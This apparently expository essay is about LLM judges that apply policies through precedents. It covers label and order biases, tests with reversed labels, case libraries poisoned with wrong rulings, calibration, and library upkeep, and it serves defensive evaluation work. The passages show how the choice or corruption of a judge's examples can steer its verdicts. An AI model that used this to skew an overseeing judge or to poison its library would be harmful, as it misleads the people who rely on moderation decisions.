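| The range of the examples | Every violating precedent involves a location tracker. A man asks how to forward his flatmate's messages to his own phone without the flatmate noticing. The judge clears the reply. |

A language model reaches a verdict by computing how probable each answer is as the next piece of text. After several records in a row that end in "violating", another "violating" becomes more probable, whatever the new case contains. The order of the records can also matter if the end of the list has more influence than the beginning.

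The other two failures arise because a few examples can fit several explanations. If every violating precedent involves both secrecy and a tracker, either could explain the rulings. The judge treats a tracker as sufficient for a violation in the husband's case and as necessary in the flatmate's, where it reads the examples much as a lawyer applying the Negative Implication canon reads a list, as complete. The clause's phrase "secretly monitor" covers the flatmate's messages, but no example shows this.

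### The most common ruling and the last one

In 2021, well before AI judges were common, *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues) documented how the mix and order of labelled examples affected GPT-3's answers. The researchers showed a small version of the model four film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative" and asked it to label another. The test reviews were evenly split, but the model heavily favoured whichever label was more common among the examples, which the researchers called majority label bias.

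They also found a recency bias, a tendency to repeat the answers nearest the end of the prompt. After three positive examples followed by one negative, the model answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. Changing only the order of the examples could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

Zhao and colleagues found that these biases typically shift all of the model's scores in one direction. For an AI judge, one could write this as

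log(p_violating / p_compliant) = e + b

where e is the evidence from the case and b is a push from the examples that is the same for every case. A positive b raises the flagging rate but leaves the ranking of cases, and therefore AUROC, unchanged. In one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, the model gave most reviews a high probability of being positive, yet moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 would have made it 94% accurate. A threshold cannot fix topic matching, because the push then depends on how much each case resembles the examples. Laya's loss of AUROC on two test sets suggests that its problem was more than a constant shift.

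Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, looked for the majority effect in a judge. Their judge, the open model LLaMA-3.1-8B, compared a model's answers to questions about short videos with reference answers, and accepted or rejected each one. They used the same 200 answers from each of two datasets throughout and changed only the four worked examples in the judge's prompt. Two people also judged every answer, and another model decided the cases where they disagreed.

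| Accepting and rejecting examples | Accepted on NExT-QA | Accepted on MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 and 2, one set | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 and 2, another set | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 and 1 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

With mostly accepting examples, the judge accepted far too many answers, but mostly rejecting examples did not have the opposite effect. On NExT-QA, the judge with three accepting examples wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. Its 73 errors were fewer than the 82 it made with one of the balanced sets, so the problem would not show in the error total alone.

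Ahmad and colleagues think the judge already leaned towards acceptance, so examples of rejected answers first had to cancel that leaning. This is hard to reconcile with the balanced sets, where the judge accepted about as many answers as people did. They tested only one set of examples for each skew, and the set with mostly accepted answers also had a different mix of question types. A separate comparison using a single example supports the general direction. The judge's acceptance rate was higher with an example of an accepted answer than with a rejected one, by about 5 points on one dataset and 7 on the other. It is unclear whether a policy judge would show the same asymmetry, because this was a small model doing a different task.

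### Whether the model uses the rulings at all

Early evidence suggested that models mostly ignore the rulings attached to examples, which would make copying them a minor worry. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave 12 models 16 examples each for tasks such as detecting hate speech and answering multiple-choice questions. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. Even when all the labels were wrong, models usually did better than with no examples, though one model lost nearly 10 points on classification.

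Min and colleagues then replaced the typical inputs in the examples with sentences from an unrelated source, which lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The examples evidently helped by showing what the inputs looked like, which answers were possible and how to format them. An AI judge with a full policy and a fixed list of answers already has most of that information, so precedents add less unless it learns from the rulings.

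Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that whether a model follows the labels in its examples depends on the model. They reversed the labels on examples for tasks such as sentiment analysis but scored the models against the correct labels, so a model that learned the reversed labels would score below chance. Small models' accuracy barely changed, while that of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Wei and colleagues counted all the GPT-3 models as small because they behaved that way, which helps explain why the results differ from those of Min and colleagues, whose largest model was GPT-3.

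Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written instructions, protected some models but not others. Google's PaLM fell to as low as 31% accuracy with every label reversed, but its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell below chance. The model text-davinci-002 was not protected, although it also belonged to an instruction-tuned family.

Later work mostly supports the view that the rulings in the examples matter. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models usually do significantly worse when the example labels are reversed. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found that reversed labels affect larger models more easily than smaller ones, and that this also holds among chat models.

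Yao and colleagues' refund experiments showed that recent models follow recorded rulings even when they also have a written policy. The experiments focused on close calls, where a precedent ought to have some influence. But on 45 of the 65 requests, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same decision in all six tries without precedents. Changing the rulings on near-copies from "deny" to "approve" still raised approval on those 45 by 27 points, so a few precedents can change a judge's verdict even on cases it decides consistently without them.

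### Resemblance without relevance

Some of Yao and colleagues' precedents deserved denial for a reason the new request did not share, such as a ban for cheating. Adding the correct ruling, "deny", to those precedents cut DeepSeek's approval rate on the new requests by about half, even though a reader applying the policy would have learned nothing new from it. DeepSeek apparently carried the denials over to requests that lacked the reason for them.

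Rulings also influenced the judge far more when the precedents were near-copies of the request. A sensible judge would also give a closer case more weight, so this alone does not prove surface copying. The extra weight becomes a problem when the near-copy differs in the deciding fact, as the healthy father in Precedent E differs from the father with dementia in Precedent D. The over-flagging with contextual examples on ModerationBench, where the closest violating posts did the most harm, is consistent with surface copying.

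The facts of the precedents affected DeepSeek's decisions even when the precedents came from a different request and were shown without rulings. Precedents that deserved approval lowered its approval rate by 22 points compared with precedents that deserved denial. Copying would have had the opposite effect. Instead, the new request seems to look weaker beside strong ones. So a developer who balances the rulings in a prompt may still have a problem if all the compliant precedents are very strong cases.

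### People copy their instructions too

*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 benchmarks whose questions were written by crowd workers after they read instructions with a few examples. On average, 73% of the examples for a benchmark shared one dominant word pattern, and so did about 61% of the questions the workers wrote. In one set of instructions, all three examples of questions about the length of events began "how long". So did 88% of the resulting test questions, although "for how much time" and "what is the duration of" would have worked as well.

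To check that the examples caused this, the researchers asked ten participants to write questions for two of the benchmarks, with and without examples in the instructions.

| Dominant pattern | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| "How long" | 38% | 68% |
| "What is the name" | 8% | 32% |

These participants wrote questions rather than ruling on cases, so their behavior is only indirect evidence about AI judges. It is more relevant to how a case library grows. If a developer shows reviewers three precedents about trackers and asks for more cases under the monitoring clause, most of the new ones will probably involve trackers, and the judge will then see a narrow range of the cases the clause covers.

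Parmar and colleagues also measured how training on a narrow set affects a model. For DROP, a benchmark of numerical questions about text, they trained a model only on questions that fit the dominant pattern, such as "how many yards". It scored 75.7 on test questions of that kind and 31.8 on the others. Training on the full set raised the score on the others to 78.9. The gap was smaller on the other benchmarks and generally smaller for larger models.

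Examples can also widen people's understanding of an instruction. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, asked crowd workers questions such as "Is there a dog in this image?" A wolf, a cartoon dog or a robot dog might count, depending on what the person asking wants. Before that, other workers searched the internet for unclear cases and gave each a short tag like "toy dog". The researchers, acting as the people who wanted the labels, then ruled on some of these cases and added them to the instructions.

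Random examples almost always made the workers more accurate than no examples, and ambiguous examples helped more than random ones. Tags alone worked better than pictures alone or pictures with their tags. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that a particular picture may represent its concept badly. An AI judge may have a similar problem with Precedent A, which includes no reason.

The workers also applied rulings to related concepts they had not seen. After learning that robot dogs did not count, they correctly excluded stuffed toys. But only nine workers used each version of the instructions. Some test images also belonged to the same categories as the examples, so part of the gain came from telling workers the answer.

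### How a shift in flagging rate looks in the scores

The first sign of copying is often a change in the flagging rate. In a made-up example, a judge rules on 1,000 cases, 100 of which are violations, before and after a developer adds precedents.

| | Without precedents | With precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Compliant cases wrongly flagged, out of 900 | 40 | 210 |
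| Flagging rate | 12% | 30% |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.45 |

The judge now catches 10 more violations but makes 170 more false flags, so the share of its flags that are correct falls from two in three to three in ten. A developer who looks only at recall will see an improvement and miss this drop in precision.

The extra flags catch more violations than random flags would. Without precedents, the judge left 880 cases unflagged, and 20 of them were violations. Flagging 180 of the 880 at random would catch about four violations, whereas the judge with precedents caught ten. To find out whether the precedents helped, the developer could let the original judge flag its 300 highest-scoring cases, so that both versions flag the same number. If the original catches 95 violations, the precedents have made the judge worse at ranking cases. If it catches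 85, they have made it better, and the developer only needs to raise the threshold.

The same shift can leave F1 almost unchanged on a test set with many violations. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 cases are violations and the judge makes both kinds of error at the same rates as before. Its F1 is then 0.874 without precedents and 0.876 with them. HateModerate has roughly this proportion of violations, which is one reason to report the flagging rate alongside F1.

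### Tests that separate learning from copying

A developer can change one property of the examples or the case and see whether the verdict responds as it should. In most of these tests on the monitoring clause, the prompt might contain Precedents A to E.

| Test | Monitoring example | If the judge applies the clause | If the judge copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the rulings | Mark A, C and E compliant and B and D violating, then ask about a man who wants to hide a tracker in his ex-wife's car | Still violating | Compliant |
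| Reorder the examples | Show the violating precedents last, then first | Same verdict | The verdict follows the last precedents |
| Change one relevant fact | Change the husband's wife from having dementia to being of sound mind | Compliant becomes violating | Same verdict for both |
| Keep the fact and change the topic | Replace the dashboard tracker with a visible door sensor that tells the husband when his wife, who has dementia, goes out | Compliant for both | Violating for the tracker, compliant for the sensor |
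| Hold out a clause | Remove every precedent on secret monitoring, but keep the clause and the precedents for other clauses | Catches about as much secret monitoring as with no precedents at all | Misses much of it |

A judge is supposed to follow precedents on borderline cases, so a verdict that changes there when the rulings are swapped may not be a sign of copying. If the owners really had ruled the GPS watch violating, a verdict that followed them would be correct. The test is more informative on plain cases, where the policy text settles the answer and a wrong ruling should not change it. If a judge's borderline verdicts never change when the rulings are swapped, it isn't learning from its precedents, even though it isn't copying them.

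Changing one relevant fact in a case gives a second case that should receive the opposite verdict. A judge that ignores the fact will give both the same verdict and get one right, so it will score 50% on such pairs, which may not look alarming in a larger test set. If a pair counts as correct only when both verdicts are right, that judge scores zero.

The hold-out test checks for the failure in the flatmate's case, where the examples seem to mark the limits of the policy. It should compare the judge with one that has no precedents, because some clauses are harder than others. A narrower test removes one kind of case within a clause. For example, a developer could leave out all the precedents about reading messages and check whether the judge still catches the flatmate's request. Pradhan and colleagues similarly checked whether people who had seen robot dogs could classify stuffed toys.

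Verdicts can change from run to run even with the same prompt, so each test needs a baseline. If a judge changes its verdict on 6% of cases when the prompt stays the same and on 9% when the examples are reordered, the order accounts for only about three percentage points.

Asking the judge to explain itself is a poor substitute for these tests. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had judges choose between two responses with irrelevant labels, such as a date of 1950 or 2025. GPT-4o's choices shifted towards the response labelled as newer by 30 points on factual questions and 16 points on another set, but the judges' justifications never mentioned the labels. A judge could similarly follow the last precedent in its prompt but attribute its verdict to consent.

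A judge can give reasons that match its verdict and still be wrong. In tests without examples, Dussert found that mistral:7b's reasons supported its scores 92.7% of the time, although the model agreed with the reference answers only about half the time. Dussert also saw small judges correctly describe a violation in the written reason and then mark the reply compliant.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

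The best-supported remedy for majority label bias is to balance the rulings in the examples. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human rate with both balanced sets, but differed by 20 to 30 points with three accepting examples. The mix of rulings doesn't have to match live traffic, where violations may be rare. Balancing the rulings doesn't help with topic matching, because the judge can still follow whichever precedent looks most like the case.

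To check for recency bias, the developer can run the judge twice with the same precedents in a different order, such as Precedent A before Precedent D and then D before A, and compare the verdicts. If they differ, a person can decide the case. The second run doubles the number of calls, so a platform might do it only for cases near the threshold.

Ahmad and colleagues recommend averaging over several sets of examples when testing a judge, because a single set can do well by chance. In their full evaluation, the best single example appeared to raise accuracy by 16 points over having none, but the average gain over five draws was 6 points, which was not statistically significant. Results from the five draws spanned 18 points on one dataset. The examples also affected the model that wrote the answers, so not all of this variation came from the judge.

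A constant push towards one ruling can also be corrected after the fact. In Zhao and colleagues' method, contextual calibration, the developer replaces the case with a blank input such as "N/A" and records the probability of each answer. The developer then divides the probabilities for each real case by those for the blank. Suppose a judge gives the blank input a probability of 0.62 for "violating" and 0.38 for "compliant", and a real case 0.58 and 0.42. The adjusted scores are

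- **violating:** 0.58 / 0.62 ≈ 0.94
- **compliant:** 0.42 / 0.38 ≈ 1.11

The verdict changes to compliant because the case looks less like a violation than the blank input did. This correction raised the average accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-2 by up to 30 points and made it vary less across prompts. But the method assumes both answers should be equally likely when there is no content. If only one case in ten is a violation, a blank input should lean towards "compliant", and removing that leaning would cause over-flagging. Choosing the threshold on human-reviewed cases with a realistic share of violations avoids the assumption.

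Topic matching requires a different choice of precedents. The surface feature should appear equally often with each ruling, so that it can't explain the rulings.

| | Secret monitoring | No secret monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Tracker** | Precedent C, the sister's bag: violating | Precedent D, the father's watch: compliant |
| **No tracker** | The flatmate's messages: violating | A brother's public blog: compliant |

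With all four cases in the prompt, a tracker no longer predicts the ruling, but secrecy still does. The flatmate's case also shows that the clause covers more than location. This fits Parmar and colleagues' advice to vary the examples in annotation instructions, and they found a large benefit from varied training data on DROP. Neither the advice nor the result comes from testing precedents in a judge's prompt, so a developer should still check the set by changing the topic of a case while keeping the relevant fact.

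Naming the concept behind each example may reduce both topic matching and narrow readings of the clause. Pradhan and colleagues' tags helped people more than the pictures they described. For a judge, a short reason next to each ruling could play the same role. For example, "hidden from someone who could object" applies to a flatmate's messages as well as to a tracker. It is also easy to add a line to the prompt saying that the examples are not a complete list, and the hold-out test would show whether it has any effect.

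Letting the judge reason before it answers seems to reduce copying but not eliminate it. Recorded rulings influenced DeepSeek less when it reasoned first, but GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 still followed swapped rulings when Yao and colleagues ran them with their default reasoning settings. A developer who relies on reasoning still needs to balance the precedents and test for copying.

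## Correcting and updating the case library

If a precedent was decided wrongly, or the policy's owners have since rewritten the clause it interprets, the judge will keep following it until someone corrects its entry in the case library. Libraries also tend to accumulate near-copies of the same case and the judge's own past verdicts, which make errors harder to remove.

### Mistaken rulings

Suppose a tired reviewer marks a reply as compliant even though it explains how to hide a tracker in a colleague's laptop bag. The judge will probably retrieve that record the next time a request involves a colleague and a tracker. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that look up records of their own past tasks. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, and the agents also repeated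 stored mistakes.

Yao and colleagues measured the effect of wrong rulings by reversing some of the rulings in a library of 468 past requests under invented refund and insurance policies. DeepSeek then decided 34 borderline requests, each alongside the three most similar stored cases. When the researchers reversed a random quarter of the rulings, DeepSeek's decisions moved about 18 points towards the wrong rulings. When they reversed the same number but chose the cases that the search ranked highest, the decisions moved 40 points. A developer who can audit only part of a library should therefore start with the precedents that the system retrieves most often.

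Yao and colleagues also tried correcting the rulings automatically. Before DeepSeek saw a retrieved case, a model decided it again from its facts, and the new decision replaced the stored ruling. All four versions of this check kept the movement below 10 points. But the check also made mistakes, and on a measure that counted them, it cut the effect of the wrong rulings by 31% to 50%, short of the researchers' 70% target. Showing the facts without any rulings worked about as well when the errors were random, but less well when they were in the cases that the search ranked highest.

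The test suits this remedy because most of the stored cases were clear, and DeepSeek had confirmed many of the rulings itself. Precedent D, the GPS watch, is in the library because the clause alone does not settle the case. If a model decided it again from the clause, the model's guess at what "secretly" means would sometimes replace the owners' ruling. It would be safer to send a precedent to a person when the model disagrees with its ruling.

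### AI verdicts stored as precedents

An AI judge produces thousands of verdicts a day, and a developer may want to add them to the library. Xiong and colleagues tested something similar with three agents. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified network attacks. Each agent started with 100 to 180 stored examples, then followed one of four policies for what to add.

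| What the agent stored | Health records, accuracy | Driving, success rate | Network attacks, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every output | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Outputs that matched the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything did worse than storing nothing on two tasks and made little difference on the third. The strict check did best on all three. The language model's approval helped a lot with the health records but let through enough bad driving plans to hurt performance. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model would presumably let fewer errors through. But a borderline case under a policy has no known right answer to check against, so the strict check has to be a ruling from someone with authority over the policy.

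Stored verdicts also make a mistake harder to undo. If the judge follows the laptop-bag ruling in 30 more cases before anyone notices the mistake, and all 30 verdicts go into the library, deleting the original record leaves 30 copies of the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou describe a similar cycle in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), where agents write rules for themselves. A faulty rule shapes the agent's actions, and the agent can later infer the same rule from records of those actions, even after someone deletes the original.

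Their remedy is to store only the records, write fresh guidance from them for each task, and then discard that guidance. This gave the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. But errors can still return through the records, and the evidence for the cycle is an association between old and new rules, which does not prove that one caused the other.

*CyberJurors* (2026) describes a system for online shopping disputes that does nearly the opposite. A language model turns past verdicts into written guidelines, and the system compares each new precedent with the stored ones so that new guidelines build on old ones. This should make the guidelines more consistent, but an early mistake could carry over into later ones.

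The policy's owners could add an AI verdict to the library only after a person has ruled on that case. Checking a sample of each batch, as Lu and colleagues do, takes much less work. But a batch passes when moderators agree with 95% of the sample, and a 40,000-case library with 5% of its rulings wrong would contain 2,000 mistakes. The owners could also record which precedents were in the judge's prompt for each stored verdict. Then, when they correct the laptop-bag ruling, they could find all 30 verdicts that may have followed it.

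### Why copies are not extra evidence

Several precedents with the same ruling should be more reliable than one, but only if their errors are independent. Suppose a judge follows the majority of five precedents, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong when at least three of the five are:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

If five rulings are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time. If all five copy a single ruling, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. Three copies are enough to lose the whole benefit of the vote, because they already form a majority.

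| Precedents that copy one ruling | Independent precedents | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 0 | 10% |

Copies can enter a library when users repost the same text, when reviewers look up the last ruling and repeat it, or when the library stores the judge's verdicts. Rulings from several different models may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which Jev, the judge that Mazzoni and Failla tested, had been confident and wrong in scoring work against a rubric. Language models gave 252 verdicts on these cases, and 242 of them (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The expected rate, based on how often each model gave that answer elsewhere, was about 50%. These were Jev's most confident errors. The models repeated its ordinary errors less often, but still more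 often than expected.

Lu and colleagues measured the damage in a policy library by varying the number of cases, and then by holding the number at 40,000 while raising the share that belonged to groups of near-duplicates. F1 here is the average over four risk levels.

| Library | Distinct groups of cases | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 cases | | 72.3% |
| 20,000 cases | | 78.4% |
| 40,000 cases, no near-duplicates | 40,000 | 83.8% |
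| 40,000 cases, half near-duplicates | 25,616 | 76.3% |
| 40,000 cases, three-quarters near-duplicates | 17,240 | 69.5% |

A library that was three-quarters near-duplicates had more than three times as many distinct situations as a library of only 5,000 cases, but it did worse. The near-duplicates probably made up many of the 16 retrieved cases and crowded out precedents with different verdicts.

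An uneven mix of rulings does similar damage. When the most common risk level had eight times as many cases as the rarest, F1 fell from 83.8% to 69.3%, and the lowest recall for any level fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. A platform that stores its decisions as they come in will get such a mix, since most posts are harmless. Lu and colleagues recommend balancing the library as cases are added.

A program that removes duplicates by deleting one of any two similar records would break up contrasting pairs such as Precedents D and E. It should merge records only if they have the same ruling for the same reason.

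### Precedents that contradict each other

Precedent C treats a reply as violating because the brother would track his sister secretly, even though he is worried about her. Suppose another reviewer later clears a reply that helps a woman secretly track her brother because he hikes alone. The two rulings would then conflict on whether secrecy outweighs worry, and the verdict on the next similar request would depend on which one the search finds.

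To find these conflicts, the developer can search for similar cases with opposite rulings. Some of the results will be legitimate contrasts like D and E, so a person has to check whether a relevant fact separates each pair. If the records list the factors on each side, code can do part of this work by running each new ruling through the consistency check from Horty's reason model, which the hiking ruling would fail.

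Once the owners have picked a ruling, they need to overrule the other record. A database field can mark it as overruled so that the search excludes it, which is safer than leaving both records in and expecting the judge to notice which is current. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tested models on overruled US Supreme Court cases and found that they relied on shallow cues, such as the fact that an earlier case cannot overrule a later one.

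### When text and precedent conflict

A precedent can also contradict the policy text. The judge needs a rule for this, and a sensible one has three steps.

1. **Check the version.** If the owners have changed the clause since the ruling, the judge ignores the precedent until somebody has reviewed it.
2. **If the ruling fits a reasonable reading of the clause, the precedent prevails,** even if the judge would have preferred another reading.
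3. **If the ruling fits no reasonable reading, the text prevails.** The system reports the conflict to the owners, who withdraw the precedent or amend the clause.

Precedent D falls under step 2 because "secretly" can mean "by concealment" and the owners chose something close to that meaning. The judge should not reopen the question for each daughter. The request from the man who wants to track his wife on the way to her surprise party falls under step 3. If a reviewer had cleared it, the ruling would contradict the plain words of the clause, and the judge would still flag similar requests until the owners wrote an exception.

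That result is harsh on the next husband who plans a party, but it lets people rely on the policy's plain words and stops one reviewer's hurried ruling from quietly repealing a clause. A lower court could not set aside a binding decision in this way. But a legislature may take years to repair a statute, while a policy's owners can amend a clause in an afternoon, so a text-first rule is less of a burden for them.

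A simpler rule, that the newest document prevails, needs no judgment and is easy to program, but it would let the hurried reviewer's decision stand. The three-step rule's weak point is that it requires judging which readings are reasonable. The owners can reduce the risk by making that judgment once, when a precedent enters the library, instead of leaving it to the judge in every case.

### Rulings that outlive their clause

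Suppose the owners replace the monitoring clause with this one: "The assistant must not help a user track another adult who has not agreed to it, unless the user is that adult's legal guardian." They now need to recheck each old precedent.

| Precedent | Ruling under the new clause | Reason under the new clause |
|---|---|---|
| A, tracker on spouse's car | Still violating | The spouse has not agreed |
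| D, watch for father with dementia | Now violating, unless the daughter is his guardian | The father has not agreed, and incapacity alone no longer excuses it |
| E, watch for father of sound mind | Still violating | He has not agreed, and whether he could object no longer matters |

Precedent E is the easiest to overlook because its ruling still stands. But its recorded reason, that the father could know about the monitoring and object, now points a judge toward the wrong ruling when the parent has dementia. Whoever updates the library has to revise the reasons as well as the rulings.

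Deleting every record that looks out of date can remove precedents that still hold. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) tested deleting facts that a system had classed as stale. With perfect classification, deletion raised accuracy by 19 to 23 points across three models. With the least reliable classification tested, it lowered accuracy by about 18 points. Wrongly deleting a fact did significantly more damage than wrongly keeping one.

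Precedents may behave differently, because a stale ruling can push a verdict the wrong way, while a judge that loses a precedent still has the policy text. But the result is a reason to suspend doubtful precedents instead of deleting them, so that reviewers can restore the ones that still apply.

### Class-RAG and quick edits

Meta's Class-RAG was an early demonstration that a developer can change a moderation system's behaviour by editing its library. Chen and colleagues trained a small Llama model to classify prompts for image generators. For each new prompt, the model reads the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. The researchers estimate that a change to the library takes effect in minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks.

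The classifier did badly on a dataset unlike its training data until the researchers added examples from that dataset's development split. Without retraining, the area under its precision-recall curve (which summarises precision at every level of recall, with 1 as a perfect score) rose from 0.229 to 0.791. More examples helped, but the early additions helped most. In a version of the test that included misspelled and garbled prompts, the average score rose from 0.235 with no added examples to 0.501 with 212 and 0.677 with 1,691.

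The researchers then swapped every label in the original library and removed the explanations. The classifier changed its verdict on 99.5% of the prompts that were really safe, but on only 12.3% of those that were really unsafe. Chen and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to Llama's safety training. A developer could therefore make such a system stricter within an hour, but adding compliant precedents might not make it more lenient. The classifier had judged the safe prompts correctly by itself, and the wrong labels reversed nearly all of those verdicts, so a mistaken "unsafe" ruling in its library would probably spread very easily.

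### How CaseLaw decides

CaseLaw, a system from Lu and colleagues at Xiaohongshu (also listed under the title *Case as Judge*), avoids this problem by not having the language model decide the verdict. The system reaches a verdict in five steps.

1. **Extract.** Software transcribes the speech in a post's videos and the text in its images. A trained model called NoteCap then writes the post's digest.
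2. **Retrieve.** The system finds the 16 library cases whose digests are most similar.
3. **Filter.** A case can vote only if its similarity to the new post reaches the threshold stored with that case.
4. **Vote.** Each remaining case casts one vote for its ruling, and the ruling with the most votes wins. If two rulings tie, the one whose cases are more similar to the post on average wins.
5. **Refer.** If no case reaches its threshold, or a tie remains, the post goes to a human moderator.

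Because each precedent has its own similarity threshold, the nearest case does not always vote. A precedent about an obvious insult might have a threshold of 0.80 and vote at a similarity of 0.83, while one about a sarcastic remark might have a threshold of 0.90 and not vote at 0.86. The researchers set each threshold on 5,000 posts separate from the library and the test set.

Referring posts to people fixes the flaw in Chen and Zhang's procedure, in which the nearest case decided the verdict even after the judge had rejected that case. Lu and colleagues don't report how many posts went to people, which matters for the cost. They count a referred post as a miss when calculating recall. Average recall was about 84%, so referrals probably made up no more than about a sixth of posts.

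### The policy change

To test updates to the library, Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 Xiaohongshu posts about hostility between men and women, which moderators rated as safe, low-risk, mid-risk or high-risk. They put 40,000 posts in the library and used 5,000 for testing. They then introduced four exemptions, including one for posts that express regret over a lost relationship and one for factual accounts of one person that do not generalise to a whole sex. The exemptions lowered the ratings of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts.

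After the researchers revised the affected rulings in CaseLaw's library, its average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9% and its average recall from 83.9% to 82.8%. The other systems' scores fell much more, except for those of the system that used only the policy text, which were the lowest to begin with. The comparison is fair only if the other systems also received the revised rulings.

One system used retrieved examples, and the researchers deliberately left its library unchanged. Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety model, applied its own categories throughout. The researchers do not report relabelling Class-RAG's library or retraining the fine-tuned model after the change.

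The scores allow a rough check of whether each system adopted the exemptions. A system that kept applying the old policy should do as well as before on the 80% of posts whose ratings stayed the same. On the other 20%, it would be right only when its mistake under the old policy matched the new rating. For Class-RAG, if such mistakes were spread evenly over the other three levels, recall should have become 0.8 × 78.6 + 0.2 × (21.4 / 3) ≈ 64.3%. The last column gives the same calculation for each system.

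| System | Recall before | Recall after | Recall expected with no knowledge of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 82.8% | 68.2% |
| Class-RAG | 78.6% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6% | 65.6% | 62.8% |
| Examples from the unrevised library | 64.9% | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| Llama Guard | 58.8% | 50.1% | 49.8% |
| Policy text alone | 49.8% | 46.1% | 43.2% |

This calculation assumes that the changes fell evenly across the test set and the risk levels. Even so, Class-RAG and the fine-tuned model did badly, only slightly better than it predicts for systems with no information about the exemptions. They may have received the old rulings. Class-RAG may also have received the new ones but made little use of them, since all the exemptions made the policy more lenient and Chen and colleagues' version followed safe examples poorly.

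The experiment is good evidence that a platform can update CaseLaw by relabelling its library, but weak evidence that CaseLaw adapts better than its rivals would with the same revised rulings. All four researchers work for Xiaohongshu, built the benchmark and set up the competing systems, so an independent test with a relabelled Class-RAG library would be useful.

### How much the trained extractor adds

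Few developers could afford the annotation that went into training NoteCap. Lu and colleagues also had three general-purpose models write digests in the same format, without changing the library, embedding model or voting rule. In this test, all three risky levels count as violating.

| Model that wrote the digests | Precision, safe posts | Recall, safe posts | Precision, violating posts | Recall, violating posts |
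|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoteCap | 85.3% | 89.0% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 80.0% | 86.2% | 95.3% | 92.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 77.5% | 84.4% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 75.5% | 82.9% | 94.1% | 91.0% |

NoteCap beat the best general model by one to five points. In the separate test on 2,000 posts, it beat raw text by about 20 points on every measure. So most of the benefit seems to come from the digest's format, which a developer can get by prompting an ordinary model. The training also made retrieval more consistent: over five runs, NoteCap's digests always retrieved the same five nearest cases, but with GPT-6.1-sol the five changed for 11.6% of safe posts.

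The test may favour NoteCap slightly. It used the same 5,000 posts the researchers had used to set the thresholds, and if NoteCap also wrote the library's digests, the other models' digests were compared with records written in a different style. A gain of one to five points is still not negligible, because CaseLaw led Class-RAG by only about five points before the policy change.

### Relabelling cases or editing a sentence

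When a policy changes, Lu and colleagues search the library using keywords and example posts that the new rule affects. Moderators read the results, revise the rulings and reasons, and save the old versions. The stored vectors stay the same because the posts have not changed.

This can still be a lot of work. If a fifth of a 40,000-case library needs new rulings, moderators would have to update 8,000 records. At a minute each, that would take about 133 hours, plus time spent checking search results that don't need changes. They may also have to reset some thresholds. A search will also miss some cases. The benchmark had old and new ratings for every post, so the researchers could in principle update all of them. If a real search found only 80% of the affected records, 1,600 stale rulings would remain.

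The owners can add a sentence to the policy in minutes, but this has no effect in CaseLaw, where the vote doesn't use the policy text. A judge that reads the policy can apply the new sentence at once, but its prompt will still contain the old precedents. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, recorded rulings influenced the models despite the written criteria, so the judge could follow three old precedents over a new clause.

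Policy edits and precedent reviews can work together if each precedent's record names the clause it applies. When the owners edit a clause, the system suspends every precedent under it. Reviewers then confirm or revise each suspended ruling and return it to the library, starting with the most frequently retrieved. Until they finish, the judge works from the new text and perhaps a few new examples. An advantage of a short, fixed list such as Precedents A to E is that a developer can reread all of it in a few minutes.

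Lu and colleagues' results seem to favour relabelling, since the model that worked from policy text alone scored below 50% before and after the change. But this was a single mid-sized open model, Qwen3.5-35B. Each of the four exemptions fits in a sentence or two, and the researchers did not test whether a stronger judge could apply them directly from the text.
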